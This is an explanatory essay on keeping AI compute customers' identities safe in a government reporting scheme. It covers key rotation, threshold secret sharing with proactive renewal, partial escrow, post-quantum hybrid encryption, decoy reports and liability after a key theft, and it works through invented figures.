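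The largest customers may have less to lose than this suggests, because outsiders can sometimes identify them without the key. Suppose 12 companies could pay for P-417, and the report shows which provider ran it. Industry news shows that five of the 12 rent from that provider, and two of those five release a large model soon after April 29. The table compares P-417 with an 800-chip job, just above the current export rule's threshold. All the figures are invented, and the comparison assumes that the same clues rule out the same share of companies in both cases.

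| Companies that could be the customer | P-417 (10,000 chips) | A job of 800 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Able to pay for the job | 12 | 300 |
| Also rent from this provider | 5 | 125 |
| Also release a model soon afterwards | 2 | 50 |
| Chance that a guess is right | 50% | 2% |

One way to measure how much information the key adds is to count the yes-or-no questions it would otherwise take to identify the customer. P-417 has two candidates, so one question is enough (log₂ 2 = 1). The smaller job has 50, so it takes between five and six (log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6).

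A rival who is 50% sure of its guess may hesitate to act, and the customer could be a thirteenth company that nobody thought could afford the job. That company would have the most to lose from exposure, since its rivals don't yet know it is competing with them.

Reporting only a size range and a month would make customers' identities harder to guess, though a stolen key would then reveal more that outsiders didn't already know. This is still worthwhile, because anyone who copies the reports can guess without the key needed to decrypt them.

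### Who is hurt most

A large AI developer usually has other products and enough money to survive a leak. A startup that has raised $40 million and spends $29 million of it on P-417 is more vulnerable. A rival that learns this knows the startup probably can't afford a second attempt, and could rush out a competing model or offer jobs to the startup's engineers while they wait for the results.

Some customers risk more than money. A company's home government may want it to use domestic chips, or may see renting from an American provider as disloyal. If that government's intelligence service steals the key, officials could question the founders or threaten their relatives, and compensation from the custodian would arrive too late to help them.

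The agency could delete these customers' names sooner than other customers' names, but a thief would then know from the early deletions which reports to look at. Keeping everyone's names for the same short time would be safer.

### Changing keys and destroying them

Suppose the scheme grows to 400 reports a year, twice the number assumed so far. If the custodian uses one key and keeps each name recoverable for five years, a single theft exposes

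400 × 5 = 2,000 names.

Now suppose the custodian creates a new pair of keys each month, and that after two years the agency deletes that month's reports and the custodian destroys the private key. The number of names at risk at any time falls to

400 × 2 = 800,

and one stolen monthly key exposes about

400 ÷ 12 ≈ 33.

These are names on reports, so the number of companies would be smaller if some customers run several jobs.

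Destroying the key protects customers better than deleting the reports. The agency can delete only its own copies, but once the custodian destroys March's private key, nobody can use it to read any copy of March's reports. In the example above, the employee who sold the key two years later could not have sold the one for P-417, because the custodian would have destroyed it about two months before the sale.

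Monthly keys help much less if all 24 are on one device, because a thief who gets into it can read all 800 names. Providers need only the public key to encrypt a name, so the custodian can put each month's private key on a separate device in a safe and take one out only when a judge orders an unmasking from that month. Retrieving devices for a few dozen unmaskings a year would be a small nuisance. Storing the keys separately would not stop an employee from copying a key on the day the custodian creates it.

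The drawback of a two-year limit is that some investigations start after it has passed. The agency could still ask the provider for an older name, but the provider would then know which customer it was asking about.

When several bodies share the key, they also have to agree to destroy it. Wagner and colleagues propose keeping encrypted identities for a fixed period, such as a year, after which the consortium would refuse to decrypt them. They also want the consortium to change its keys on a schedule, so that honest members can prevent anyone from reading old data. If decryption requires three of five shares, three honest holders can do this by erasing their shares of an old key, because the two remaining shares can't decrypt anything.

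### Renewing the shares

Even with monthly keys, a thief has two years to collect three shares of the same key. The thief could break into the law firm one spring, bribe someone at the digital rights group that winter and get the last share a year later. *Proactive Secret Sharing*, a 1995 paper by Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, offers a remedy. The holders regularly replace their shares without changing the key, and old shares don't work with new ones.

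In the earlier two-of-three example, the secret was 5, the line was 5 + 3x modulo 11, and the court, the privacy group and the law firm held the shares 8, 0 and 3. To renew the shares, they add a random line that equals zero at x = 0, such as 4x:

(5 + 3x) + 4x = 5 + 7x (mod 11)

The new shares are 1, 8 and 4, and the secret is still 5. Suppose a thief stole the court's old share, 8, and now steals the law firm's new share, 4. The line through those two points is 10 + 9x, so the thief wrongly calculates the secret as 10.

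Nobody should know the added line, because anyone who did could convert old shares into new ones. Each holder therefore picks a random line through zero and privately sends every other holder the line's value at that holder's position. Each holder adds the values it receives, and its own line's value at its own position, to its old share, then erases the old share.

Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that must last five years. If the holders renew their shares every week, a thief has one week instead of five years to steal enough of them. The method also lets the other holders rebuild a lost or damaged share and reveal it only to its owner, which would help a law firm whose device had failed.

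Renewal doesn't help if a thief gets three shares between two renewals, because the thief can then calculate the private key, which renewal leaves unchanged. It also fails if holders leave old shares in their backups. Weekly renewal would burden holders whose devices have no network connection, since staff would have to carry messages between the devices. Monthly renewal seems more realistic, and the holders could renew their shares of all 24 keys in one session.

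### Slowing a thief down

The custodian can also limit what someone can do with its device. If the device accepts only one encrypted name at a time and decrypts at most two a day, a thief who controls it needs

800 ÷ 2 = 400 days

to read everything. An auditor who compares the device's count with the judge's orders every month should notice long before then. A thief who wants only the name behind P-417 still needs just one decryption, and the limit is useless against someone who has copied the key out of the device. It could also delay a proper investigation. If four jobs fit a tip, decrypting all four names would take two days, so a judge should be able to raise the limit.

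Partial escrow makes every unmasking expensive, wherever the key is. Azimian, Mohajeri and colleagues, in *A Verifiable Partial Key Escrow, Based on McCurley Encryption Scheme*, trace the idea to Adi Shamir, who also invented the standard method of secret sharing. In 1995 he suggested giving the custodian only 8 bits of a 56-bit key. Anyone who wanted to decrypt a message would have to find the other 48 bits by trial and error, from

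2⁴⁸ ≈ 281 trillion possibilities.

A compute scheme could do the same by encrypting each name with its own 128-bit key and giving the custodian 80 of the bits. A computer that tests a billion keys a second would need up to 78 hours to find the name behind P-417, and up to about seven years to find 800 names. But a thief with a thousand such computers could find all 800 names in less than three days. This kind of protection also weakens as computers improve, as Wagner and colleagues point out.

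Designers can also misjudge how much computation an attack would take. According to Azimian and colleagues, the cryptographer Silvio Micali believed that breaking his version would take more than 2⁴⁰ steps, but two other researchers found a much faster method.

A 2018 proposal by Wright and Varia sets the cost in money instead. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler report that the scheme could make each message cost between $1,000 and $1 million to decrypt. At the lower price, a thief could read 800 names for $800,000, which an intelligence service would gladly pay. At the higher price, the same names would cost $800 million, but 30 lawful unmaskings a year would cost the agency $30 million. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler also warn that a well-funded attacker can increase its budget. Partial escrow seems a poor fit for compute because the thieves most interested in the names, governments and large AI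 companies, have more computing power than almost anyone else.

### Encryption that has to last

All these limits work only if a thief has to get the private key from the custodian. If the encryption is weak, the thief can calculate the private key from the public key, and destroying the custodian's copy won't help.

In RSA, a common form of public-key encryption, the public key contains a very large number made by multiplying two primes. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu announced that he had factored an 862-bit number of this kind (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). On September 19, Stephen Weis factored an 896-bit one with the AI model Claude and published the two primes (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*).

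*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the second calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work one AI chip would do in 30 years. That is roughly 263,000 chip-hours, or $526,000 at $2 per chip-hour. If the work divided perfectly, the 10,000 chips in P-417 could have done it in about 26 hours.

A competent custodian would use a much longer RSA key. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, judged in September that ordinary computers still could not break 2,048-bit keys. A large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster, would break RSA at any practical key length. It would also break elliptic-curve encryption, the main alternative in use today. Nobody has built one that large, but a thief could copy the encrypted reports now and decrypt them if one is built.

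Ordinary computers may also threaten cryptography sooner than expected. On December 2, 2026, the NSA and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use, though they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed three days later that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, by mid-2027.

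Officials have not named the weak algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that outside experts suspect a widely used type of elliptic curve, and that NIST will soon publish a faster timetable for retiring older encryption. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that federal agencies already have to finish switching by 2030 instead of 2035.

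A new compute scheme should therefore use post-quantum encryption from its first report. This would rule out some existing designs. Wagner and colleagues built their prototype on a threshold version of RSA, which a compute consortium would need to replace.

The post-quantum standards are newer and might have their own flaws. In November 2026 a group of cryptographers examined a new attack, found by Anthropic, on the type of mathematics behind NIST's main standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack would take vastly more computation than earlier ones, which were already impractical. It still recommends using the highest security level each application can support, building systems that can switch algorithms quickly, and using hybrids that combine schemes based on different mathematics.

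A hybrid suits customer names well. The provider would encrypt each name with one scheme and then encrypt the result with another, so a thief would have to break both. For 400 short names a year, the extra work is trivial. The ability to switch algorithms also helps, but it protects only names that nobody has copied yet.

Two other approaches avoid the problem. In the first, the provider keeps the names and gives the agency only a hash commitment, so there is no private key to calculate. In the second, providers could split each name itself into shares and deliver them to five holders. No amount of computing would recover a name from two shares, but the holders would have to store data as well as keys, and the providers would need a safe way to deliver the shares.

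### After a theft

The custodian's log won't show a theft of this kind, but the custodian could detect one by planting decoys, which are reports of imaginary jobs by made-up companies with working email addresses. If someone writes to one of these companies, the key has probably leaked. If ten of 810 reports are decoys and an extortionist contacts 20 of the companies at random, the chance of reaching at least one decoy is about 22%. Decoys wouldn't detect a spy who reads the names but contacts nobody. The auditor should keep the list of decoys, both to hide it from a thief in the agency's computers and to correct the agency's statistics.

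If the alarm goes off, the custodian stops using the stolen key and publishes a new public key, and providers switch to it the same day. A custodian that changes its key every month will have practiced this many times. The agency disconnects its stored reports from the network until the custodian has moved them to a new key. In the meantime, investigators with an urgent case can take a court order to the provider.

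Customers also need to know, but a custodian that has only the key can't identify them. It can tell the agency which month's key is missing, the agency can list the codes, and the providers can write to the customers behind them. The agency should get perhaps a day's warning, so that investigators can act before a suspect learns that its name may have leaked. All 33 or so customers should then receive the same letter, because a different letter for suspects would identify them. Providers should first telephone any customers who may be in danger.

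The rest of the plan depends on the custodian.

| Custodian | What a theft exposes | Who investigates | Who takes over | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Its own customers | The agency, with outside experts | Nobody can fully replace it | The provider, if its contracts allow |
| Regulating agency | Customers of every provider | The inspector general and GAO | A body outside the department | Taxpayers, if Congress permits claims |
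| Court that stores the key | The same | A panel named in the statute | An independent custodian | Taxpayers, if Congress permits claims |
| Independent custodian | The same | GAO | A successor named in advance | Its insurer and a compensation fund |
| Several bodies | No names until enough shares are gone | An auditor who holds no share | A new holder for each one removed | All the holders, in fixed proportions |
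| No one | Only what is in a provider's files | The provider's usual regulators | Nobody needs to | The provider, if its contracts allow |

A provider may want to hide the theft because the news could drive customers to its competitors. The statute should set a deadline for reporting the theft and a penalty for missing it. Moving the list of codes to another company would achieve little while the names stay in the provider's billing files, so improving the provider's security matters more.

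An agency has a similar reason to keep quiet, and it also controls the reports investigators would need. The inspector general should be able to suspend the agency's use of the key without the Secretary's consent. The statute should also let another court take over approving requests if a thief has gained access to the first court's sealed applications, because those describe the agency's suspicions.

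An independent custodian would struggle most with paying for the damage. If each of 33 customers loses $5 million, the amount assumed earlier for an honest AI company, the custodian would owe $165 million. A fee of 0.1% of each job's price would bring in only $11.6 million a year, even from 400 jobs the size of P-417, so a single theft could cost 14 years' income. If one key covered all 2,000 names, the same assumption gives a loss of $10 billion, which an insurer probably wouldn't cover. Monthly keys reduce the worst case for one key to an amount an insurer might cover for a high enough premium.

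The holders have more time to react if they tell each other about every loss. When the law firm discovers that its share was stolen, the other four can renew theirs, exclude the firm and give a new share to a replacement without contacting customers. If each holder hides its loss to avoid embarrassment, they may discover too late that three shares were lost in the same month. Each of those three holders could then argue that its share alone revealed nothing. The statute should make the three jointly responsible for compensation, with a smaller payment for any holder that reported its loss within a day.
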